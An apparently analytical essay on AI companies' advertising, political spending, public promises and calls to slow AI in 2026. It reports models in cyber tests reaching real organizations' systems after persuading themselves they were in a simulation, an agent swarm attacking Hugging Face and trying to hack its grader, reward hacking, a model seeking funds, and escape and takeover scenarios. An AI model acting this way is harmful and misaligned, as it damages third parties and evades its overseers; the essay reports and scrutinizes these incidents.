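He was mostly right about the depiction. The trainer's plug is part of his advice, whereas OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. The commercials don't name ChatGPT, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on *Good Morning America* that they weren't about any company other than Anthropic. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced its ads a few weeks before. But the line at the end of the commercials was true, and many viewers would have recognized the scene as satire.

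Altman's reply was also misleading in places. He wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", but Claude has a free version. He also wrote that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole US. That may well be true, but only the two companies have the numbers to check it.

Anthropic was fairer in *Claude is a space to think*, the post it published alongside the campaign. It acknowledged that "not all advertising implementations are equivalent" and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would give a company a reason to maximize the time people spend chatting, when the most useful conversation might be a short one, and that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

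Events have partly confirmed the argument about expansion. In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads directly, as part of a plan to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By the end of August its ads were running in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. It is also working with an advertising firm on ads that reply when a user talks to them, according to Martechvibe's *OpenAI Partners with Smartly to Bring Conversational Ads to ChatGPT*. Such ads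 are much more like Anthropic's trainer than a labeled box under an answer is.

But the expansion doesn't mean that OpenAI has broken its central promise. The company says advertisers still have no influence on ChatGPT's answers and can't see private conversations. It also says its measures of users' trust have stayed strong, though the August announcement gave no figures. Outsiders could test the claim about answers by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, then comparing how often it recommends advertisers' products. They would need to ask each question many times because the answers vary.

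Anthropic has so far kept its promise that Claude would "remain ad-free", with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users hadn't asked for. Its October share-sale filing showed no ad tier or sponsored answers, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* (2026) also reported that the company was still ruling out ads, but suggested that its stock market listing and large financial commitments could test that position. Rijo reported that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power.

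This is a much better promise than the alternatives. In January Google said only that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which would still be true if it made such plans the next day. A single sponsored link in Claude would break Anthropic's promise. Anthropic did leave open the possibility of changing the policy, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users. The promise doesn't mention commissions, which could give the company a financial interest in what Claude recommends without showing users any ads.

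Keeping the promise costs Anthropic some revenue, but probably far less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and usage fees, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and a free version supported by ads. A company with Anthropic's customers might have made the same promise even if it cared little about users, so the promise is only modest evidence of Anthropic's motives.

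Marketing experts admired the campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Ritson called it "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced". His opinion of the strategy doesn't show that anyone trusted Claude more after watching.

### What the essays and policy papers ask for

Kahn summarizes Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as arguing that the wealthy should help society cope with AI's economic effects, and calling for progressive taxes that might specifically target AI companies' profits. Amodei told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

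Kahn called the essay a "novella-length marketing message" as well as a sincere call to action. He noted that Amodei often cites Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's character, as protection against dangers such as bioterrorism. The constitution helps set Claude apart from its competitors, so a reader who accepts the argument also has a reason to buy Claude.

In June, Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" was more specific about what governments should do. He wrote that Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that the most powerful models should have to pass outside tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up AI research. The government would be able to block or reverse a model's release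 if the tests showed unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane.

In the rest of the essay, Amodei calls on drug regulators to prepare for a flood of AI-designed medicines. He wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the US, and he wants the government to stop buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies. He also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries, but doesn't mention that this would benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. He doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting an outside veto on its models before the law requires one.

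Amodei mainly asks the public to keep worrying constructively. He rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and describes public concern as democratic accountability at work. Anthropic's large advertising budget doesn't quite contradict this, since a company can advertise a product without treating public worry as a marketing problem. That distinction is harder to maintain for the "hard questions" commercial Anthropic released the following month, because its subject was the public's worry about AI.

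Altman's messages are shorter and more hopeful. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, he argued that the world should first solve how to make AI do what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also focused on access in his reply to the Super Bowl commercials, and ended it by saying that this time belongs to "the builders, not the people who want to control them."

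OpenAI publishes its detailed requests as policy papers. In January its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, offered midterm candidates from both parties a list of ideas that included free access to basic AI tools, according to *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026). A later paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start and that would pay Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

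A critic writing for Tech Policy Press compared this paper with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports for frontier models, and OpenAI's paper recommends both. The critic acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. But in its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed three state laws on frontier AI, so it has either changed its mind about states making the rules or objected to something else in the bill. Amodei writes in a footnote to his June essay that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

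By June both companies were asking the federal government for mandatory testing of the most capable models, and both would let a strong enough federal law override state laws. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that does badly in testing, while OpenAI's agenda calls for federal evaluations and "enforceable accountability" but doesn't propose a power to block a model.

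### Money in elections

AI money reached the 2026 midterm elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. The figures below are from Stan, Anthropic's announcements and Sledge's analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

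| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

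Anthropic made two gifts of $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action. When it announced the second in July, Anthropic (2026) said that both were solely for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". In its February announcement of the first gift, Anthropic (2026) complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side but didn't mention this limit.

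The limit has less effect than it might seem to, because if Anthropic pays for the network's educational work, other donors' money can go to elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. Still, Anthropic's political spending matches its public positions, whatever its motives. Public First Action supports the policies that Anthropic argues for under its own name, including transparency rules, export controls on chips and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger.

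OpenAI's position is more awkward. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said Brockman and his wife supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have any insight into its operations. Two days later OpenAI published the policy agenda backing New York's RAISE Act, one of the three state laws. Bores co-wrote that law, and Leading the Future was spending millions to keep him out of Congress.

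Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. OpenAI isn't responsible for everything he does with his own money, but people outside the company have understandably mistaken his donations for the company's. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) listed OpenAI itself among the sources of the roughly $100 million that the group had when it launched. Election records can show whose name is on a donation, but only internal messages could show how separate the company and the group are.

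*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, also named OpenAI and Altman among the companies and people who had together given over $180 million to industry super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's denial, which came almost four months earlier and covered super PACs, candidates and campaigns but didn't mention nonprofits.

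OpenAI also criticized astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like a grassroots movement, and said that groups should be honest about whom they represent. Leading the Future has its own transparency problem. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment. Routing money through such companies may prevent voters from finding out which advertising agencies, consultants or influencers received it.

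Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. The $79 million total does not include their spending because it covers only congressional races. Meta wants to elect state politicians who are friendly to AI, which fits with its commercials about the good its data centers do.

The political spending doesn't seem to have achieved much. Bores lost his June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had already complained in October about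 the results of AI money in politics, rather than the practice, saying it was clearly not working.

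## Anthropic's "hard questions" campaign and its promise to report back

Anthropic's July 2026 commercial is easier to test than most advertising because the company promised to report what it was doing about the public's questions and to be clear about where it might fall short. That promise became relevant three weeks later, when the company made the embarrassing disclosure that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers.

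### The film and the promise

The film, "There's Hope in Hard Questions", runs for 90 seconds and continues the "Keep thinking" campaign. The agency Mother made it and Myles McAuliffe directed it, according to Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* It uses still photographs with voiceovers. STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), written by a company that did research for the film, describes the pictures as a mix of everyday snapshots, photojournalism and "outright provocative imagery". The film aired extensively during the World Cup.

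The film opens with images ranging from burning houses to forests, according to DesignRush's *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public*. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, and others wonder why people need it at all. The questions then become more hopeful, and one person asks, "Could AI help people stop feeling misunderstood?" In the last shot, someone looks out to sea as the title appears. Creative Moment called the film a collage of questions rather than answers. That's accurate, but the order of the questions partly acts as an answer, because a viewer who starts with a burning house and ends at the seaside may well feel reassured without being given a reason.

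The campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings of people Anthropic met while traveling across the US. Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness, asks whether AI will help with quicker diagnosis. Visitors can send in their own questions or follow a link labeled "See our progress so far". Anthropic writes on the site that it "exists to answer the hardest questions about AI" and that it addresses them through what it builds, including its products. By that reasoning, selling Claude is a way of addressing people's worries, which suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

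Anthropic says it had already listened to many people, citing a survey of 52,000 Americans, interviews with 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, dozens of focus groups, and anonymized data on how people use Claude. Creative Moment described this as conversations with more than 120,000 people, but the 81,000 users were interviewed by Anthropic Interviewer, the company's software for conducting interviews at scale, rather than by a person. They all already used Claude, so they can't represent people who avoid AI because they distrust it. The American survey represents those people better, and Anthropic reported that its respondents wanted accountability from AI companies.

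In return for people's questions, Anthropic promised to report "the specific actions we're taking to address those questions" and to be clear about how it "might fall short of our stated goals". Reporting actions is easier than answering the questions, because a company could spend years addressing one from the announcement, such as "Who decides the rules for AI?", and report every meeting and donation without the public learning the answer.

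"Might fall short" is also weaker than "have fallen short". Any company selling shares has to list things that might go wrong, and it can do so frankly and at length without admitting any failure. And because the "stated goals" are Anthropic's own, it could meet all of them and still leave the people who sent in questions unsatisfied.

Still, a reader can check whether the company publishes anything, whether it names specific actions, and whether it admits failures. Publicly known failures are the best test, because anyone can see whether the company has omitted or downplayed them.

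On the day the film came out, Anthropic (2026) also announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its post about the campaign, Anthropic credited the Trust with "impartial oversight" of its progress on public benefit. Having a famous new trustee made this oversight sound more impressive, whether or not anyone planned the timing.

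### What people made of it

Altman said the film looked like satire. He runs a competitor that Anthropic had mocked in February, but people without a competing product disliked the film too.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was warning about AI and extinction long before Anthropic existed, objected to companies using AI risk to build their image. He takes the danger at least as seriously as Anthropic does, so his objection doesn't come from complacency. There is also a good practical reason to agree with him. If people associate the danger with one brand, those who dislike the brand have an excuse to dismiss the danger, and every new warning sounds like part of the campaign.

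Some viewers objected to an image of a cemetery. Because a photograph, like the spoken questions, is not a claim, Anthropic could bring mass death to mind without saying that AI would cause it. Anthropic and its agency chose which fears to show and picked images that would catch people's attention, though the company can defend each image as a reflection of what people told it they feared.

Fast Company Middle East made a more commercial criticism. Anthropic's commercials about ads in chatbots had won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, and in March the company had sued the Trump administration for labeling it a supply chain risk. Both helped make it look like the good company in a suspect industry. The magazine argued that people then judge everything Anthropic does by that standard, so its next commercial can easily seem pandering or trivial. The same reasoning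 applies more strongly to an accident, which does more damage to the reputation of a company that has presented itself as careful, as happened to Pan Am.

The favorable reactions came mostly from people who write about marketing. ContentGrip's *Anthropic turns AI skepticism into brand strategy* treats uncertainty as something every serious AI brand now has to market through, not as a weakness. It praises the film's openness about doubt, but mainly as a selling technique. None of these reactions, for or against, could establish whether the company would keep its promise. That depended on what it did once it had bad news to report.

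### The July incidents

On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, a common type of cybersecurity test in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake.

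Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Even one incident is serious when the systems belong to somebody else, however low the rate, and the count depends on how well Anthropic searched.

Anthropic started investigating on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and published its findings a week later. But the earliest incident had happened in April, and nobody had noticed it for about three months. Replying to a letter from Anthropic, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), dated August 31, more or less concedes the point. It acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation and that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample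 of test transcripts, after the fact.

Publishing still brought Anthropic bad publicity at an awkward time. The company had announced in June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares, as CFO Dive noted, and the disclosure led to headlines such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The disclosure is reasonable evidence of candor, since a careless company might have kept quiet. The evidence would be stronger if only Anthropic could have revealed what happened, but any of the three organizations involved could have made the story public, so even a careless company might have published.

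Representative Lori Trahan said that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings. In a letter on August 10, Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic for the logs of the incidents and called for a full investigation, including into whether the company was negligent.

### What Anthropic told Congress

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models' goals were misaligned. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, quoted the line in October in a list of complaints about the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprinted the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

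The line is defensible if read narrowly. The models were trying to win the exercise Anthropic had given them, not pursuing a secret aim of their own, and they would not have reached anyone's real systems if the internet connection had been closed. Anthropic had also told them, wrongly, that they had no connection, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

But the explanation leaves out what the models did once they had evidence that the systems were real. According to Anthropic's August 24 reply, as quoted by Casar, a model recognized that one of its actions would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" and went ahead. The badly configured test gave the model the opportunity but doesn't explain that reasoning.

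In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain the model's actions.

The August 31 post was much franker than the line in the letter. In it, Anthropic said the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning: the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had seen both problems before and had described them in earlier system cards.

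Readers of Anthropic's website got a fuller explanation than Congress got from that line. The two explanations call for different remedies. If an open connection was the whole problem, Anthropic and its partners can close it. If the models will also find reasons to continue despite warning signs, closing the connection leaves that problem in place, and a legislator has more reason to want outside supervision of the company.

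Anthropic later retreated from the wording. Ethan Perez, one of its safety researchers, said publicly that it was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding. In October Dario Amodei replied at length to Calvin's list. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and several other things better, and took responsibility. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also suggested that some rate of error is normal. That's fair for a company that writes many letters, but this error made Anthropic look better to the people who might regulate it. If its mistakes were random, some would make it look worse than the facts warranted, but one letter is too little evidence to tell whether they are.

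### Admissions and unanswered questions

The August 31 post contains the kind of reporting Anthropic promised in July. It names specific actions and failures, some of which outsiders could not have discovered.

Anthropic disclosed that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. These are the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for succeeding, and a badly built one can teach the model to cheat. In April the company froze all changes to its production models' training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for what they wrote in their private reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Even after the overhaul, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct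 warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic suspected that these flaws had contributed to the incidents, and ran an experiment to see whether they could. It trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models.

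The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model reckless. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's other models than it might seem, because Claude models had already done harmful things outside simulations. Either the simulations lacked something present in the real cases, or the models behave differently from one run to the next.

The company also listed what it had changed. It had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments. It built a monitor that blocks a model's action in real time if the model tries to escape a test, and it now asks outside testers to confirm before each run that the environment is sealed. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That move is more informative than a commercial about trust because taking engineers off products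 costs money. However, most of the security work came before the incidents, and almost none of it covered outside tests.

On September 2, two days after the post, Casar wrote that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of his questions and had not released the logs. He asked how often in the past year a model that Anthropic used internally had acted outside its authorized environment, and whether the company had told anyone. He also asked what period the 141,006 runs covered, whether Anthropic could now say that there were no other incidents, and how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

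Anthropic could presumably answer these factual questions, at least in part. It may have good reasons to withhold the full logs, which could expose the affected organizations or show others how to repeat the attacks, but those reasons don't apply to a count or a date range. Casar also asked whether Anthropic would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails to prevent a recurrence. That is closer to a demand for a change of policy, which a company can refuse without concealing anything.

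Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review and would share more "in the coming weeks". Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full and to name a date. Without a date, the promise of a review is weak for the same reason as the promise in the July announcement, which also had none.

Anthropic continued to publish. Its *Alignment* page lists the company's own assessment of the incidents and an October 9 report with examples of unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use. The report addresses the subject of Casar's question about internal models, but its examples can't replace the number he asked for, because a company that chooses its own examples can leave others out.

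### Amodei on winning back trust

On August 15, Amodei posted the statement rejecting a "glitzy marketing campaign" as a way to win back trust. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (excerpted by Willison). According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he was responding to people who blamed his warnings about jobs and concentrated power for the public's hostility to AI.

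He posted this five weeks after his company began running a commercial about trust during the World Cup. The commercial doesn't have the "positive spin" he objected to, so he wasn't quite contradicting it. But if it takes results to change people's minds, it isn't obvious what the commercial was supposed to achieve.

Amodei's standard is demanding, and it can be checked, since people can tell whether somebody has cured a disease. It is also an odd standard to set two weeks after the July disclosure. A cure for cancer would show that Anthropic's models are useful, but not that the company can keep them out of other people's computers, and a reckless company might find the cure sooner. People who ask whether they can trust an AI company often mean both whether its models will be useful and whether it can control them. Amodei called undelivered benefits "by far the most accurate criticism" when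 doubts about control were in the news.

### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's main attempt to report back came in October, in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that the company had made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The July promise had no date, but she promised to publish such a report every year, so a missing report will now count as a broken promise.

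Her examples respond fairly directly to her brother's complaint about undelivered benefits. Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins of a kind many medicines rely on. It helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce reports on an Ebola outbreak in less than an hour instead of up to a day. People defending computer systems used it to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws.

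The Ebola and security examples are easier to check than "AI that you can trust" because they involve outside organizations and specific quantities. But they mostly measure work done faster or problems found, so a reader would need to know what happened afterward to judge the benefit. For instance, dashboards made with Claude showed that health workers in Burkina Faso had attended only 1,762 births, although over 6,000 women had sought prenatal care. The team there is investigating the gap, which could prove very valuable, but many of the women may simply have given birth at another clinic.

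The assessment itself takes up 12 pages and has five parts, which Anthropic calls pillars. Each is named after a goal. The table pairs the goals, as Anthropic defines them on the report's web page, with questions from the campaign. The pairings are approximate, and Anthropic did not make them.

| Pillar | What it would mean | A related question from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | People can build and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Can AI be trusted? |
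| 2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | Who decides the rules for AI? |
| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Does AI make the world a more dangerous place? |
| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Growth allows every person to pursue a good life | Can AI help scientists cure diseases? |
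| 5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | Can AI give my children a better future? |

The title of pillar 1 attracted ridicule. Mowshowitz headed a section of his October post "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Anthropic wasn't claiming that they were. The other titles are also in the present tense, and nobody could think that AI safety is already a universal practice backstopped by law. But Anthropic is partly to blame, because the report's table of contents lists the title directly under the heading "Our assessment", where it looks like a finding. The wording was especially unfortunate less than three months after the July disclosure.

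A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic controls very little of what the pillars describe. Daniela Amodei acknowledged in the foreword that the company can reach some of its goals only by working with others. Still, goals this broad make it hard to hold any one company to account. Anthropic can claim some of the credit if economic growth speeds up, while the blame can fall on governments and competitors if it doesn't. Pillar 1 is closest to Anthropic's own work, but progress on it is also hard to measure, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't prove the problem is solved.

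Under Pillar 3, Anthropic can help democracies "hold the lead" by building better models than its competitors, because it is an American company near the front of the field. It would want to do that even without a public mission, so we can learn little from this work about how seriously it takes the mission.

In July Anthropic acknowledged that people feared for their jobs, for creative work, and for their ability to think for themselves and connect with one another. None of the five definitions mentions any of these worries, although "human flourishing" is vague enough to cover them all. The definitions also do little to answer the person in the film who asked who would hit the brakes. Regulators might do it if pillar 2 came true. Until then, a company that wants democracies to keep their lead has a reason not to slow down, at least while Chinese developers are close behind.

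The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are better placed to criticize it than its employees are. But the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, and the table of contents lists no statement from an outside auditor. The Trust can also demand outside audits of Anthropic's separate risk reports. It had not used that power when The Next Web covered one of those reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the trustees demanded an audit and Anthropic published the result, that would support the company's claim to "impartial oversight" more than any commentary from the Trust.

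In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at substantial commercial cost, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and its recent commitment of 5% of its shares to a fund described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). This is a better argument than the film made, because a careless company would find at least some of these things too expensive to copy. But Amodei drew up the list himself, just as Calvin drew up a list of the company's failings.

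On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, joined a coalition of critics in attacking the company's safety branding. In their statement, published in the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the critics say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Reporting back could not answer that objection, because it is about whether Anthropic should be building such systems at all.

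Anthropic has partly kept its July promise. It published a report and publicly admitted some serious failures, but it also gave Congress an explanation that it later had to retract. It's unclear how much of the candor came from the promise, because Anthropic was already publishing system cards and risk reports before the film. OpenAI, whose advertising hardly mentions trust, published a full technical report on its own incident on August 26, and Casar said Anthropic should match it. A serious accident and a demanding congressman may lead a company to disclose more than an advertising campaign does. The next Public Benefit Report, due around October 2027, will be a better test, since Anthropic will have had a full year to decide which of its failures to include.

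## The calls to slow AI in autumn 2026 and what followed

On September 8, 2026, eight days after Anthropic published its account of what it had fixed since July, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X in the first of seven posts. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), the thread drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI did.

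Reports differ on what Coxon wanted. The Associated Press described him as calling for a pause in development. According to a longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), he asked the leading US companies to agree on a pace for building new abilities, and to pause if necessary. He also thought a private company shouldn't decide in its internal chat whether to start training a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

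Companies talked about both a pause and an agreed pace that autumn. A pause stops training or release for a time, while a slower pace lets both continue, and outsiders can check it only if somebody says how fast is too fast. Companies also made conditional offers, which require no action until the condition is met, and requests for law, which leave a company free to carry on until the law passes.

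Two senior figures at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

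OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly said that week that AI companies might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable and AI automated more of their research (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also worried by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

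Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is more useful than most because it has a time frame, between March and September 2027, and describes an ability that evaluators could look for. If no takeover happens, he could still say the danger was real and people averted it.

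He also explained why he hadn't supported the slowdown others proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, he said, so studying them for such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

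His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support because it is legally challenging.
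3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

So Anthropic, on its own, promised only to let people watch, not to slow down. Amodei was open about this, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier for a company to accept, but it also makes acceptance weaker evidence of concern, because a company that cared only about its lead could accept the plan too.

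Anthropic had gone further in June. Its *When AI builds itself* described the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement and supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). It suggested missile treaties as a loose model and called for a credible way to show that each company had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, didn't think the call was genuine. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei.

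Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the September essay within hours. He thought the word "frontier" sounded statesmanlike but served to protect incumbents from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

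If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so Anthropic had less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up. But Musk and Hassabis, whose companies were behind, also supported the idea. They may have been sincerely worried, or they may have known that agreeing with an essay committed them to nothing.

### The United Nations and the White House

On September 23 Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He argued that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control.

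Taken literally, this rule is much stricter than anything in Amodei's essay. Nobody knows how to rule out a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and Hubinger had just put the chance of extinction a hundred times higher. In practice, how strict the rule is depends on who decides whether a case is strong, and for now each company judges its own.

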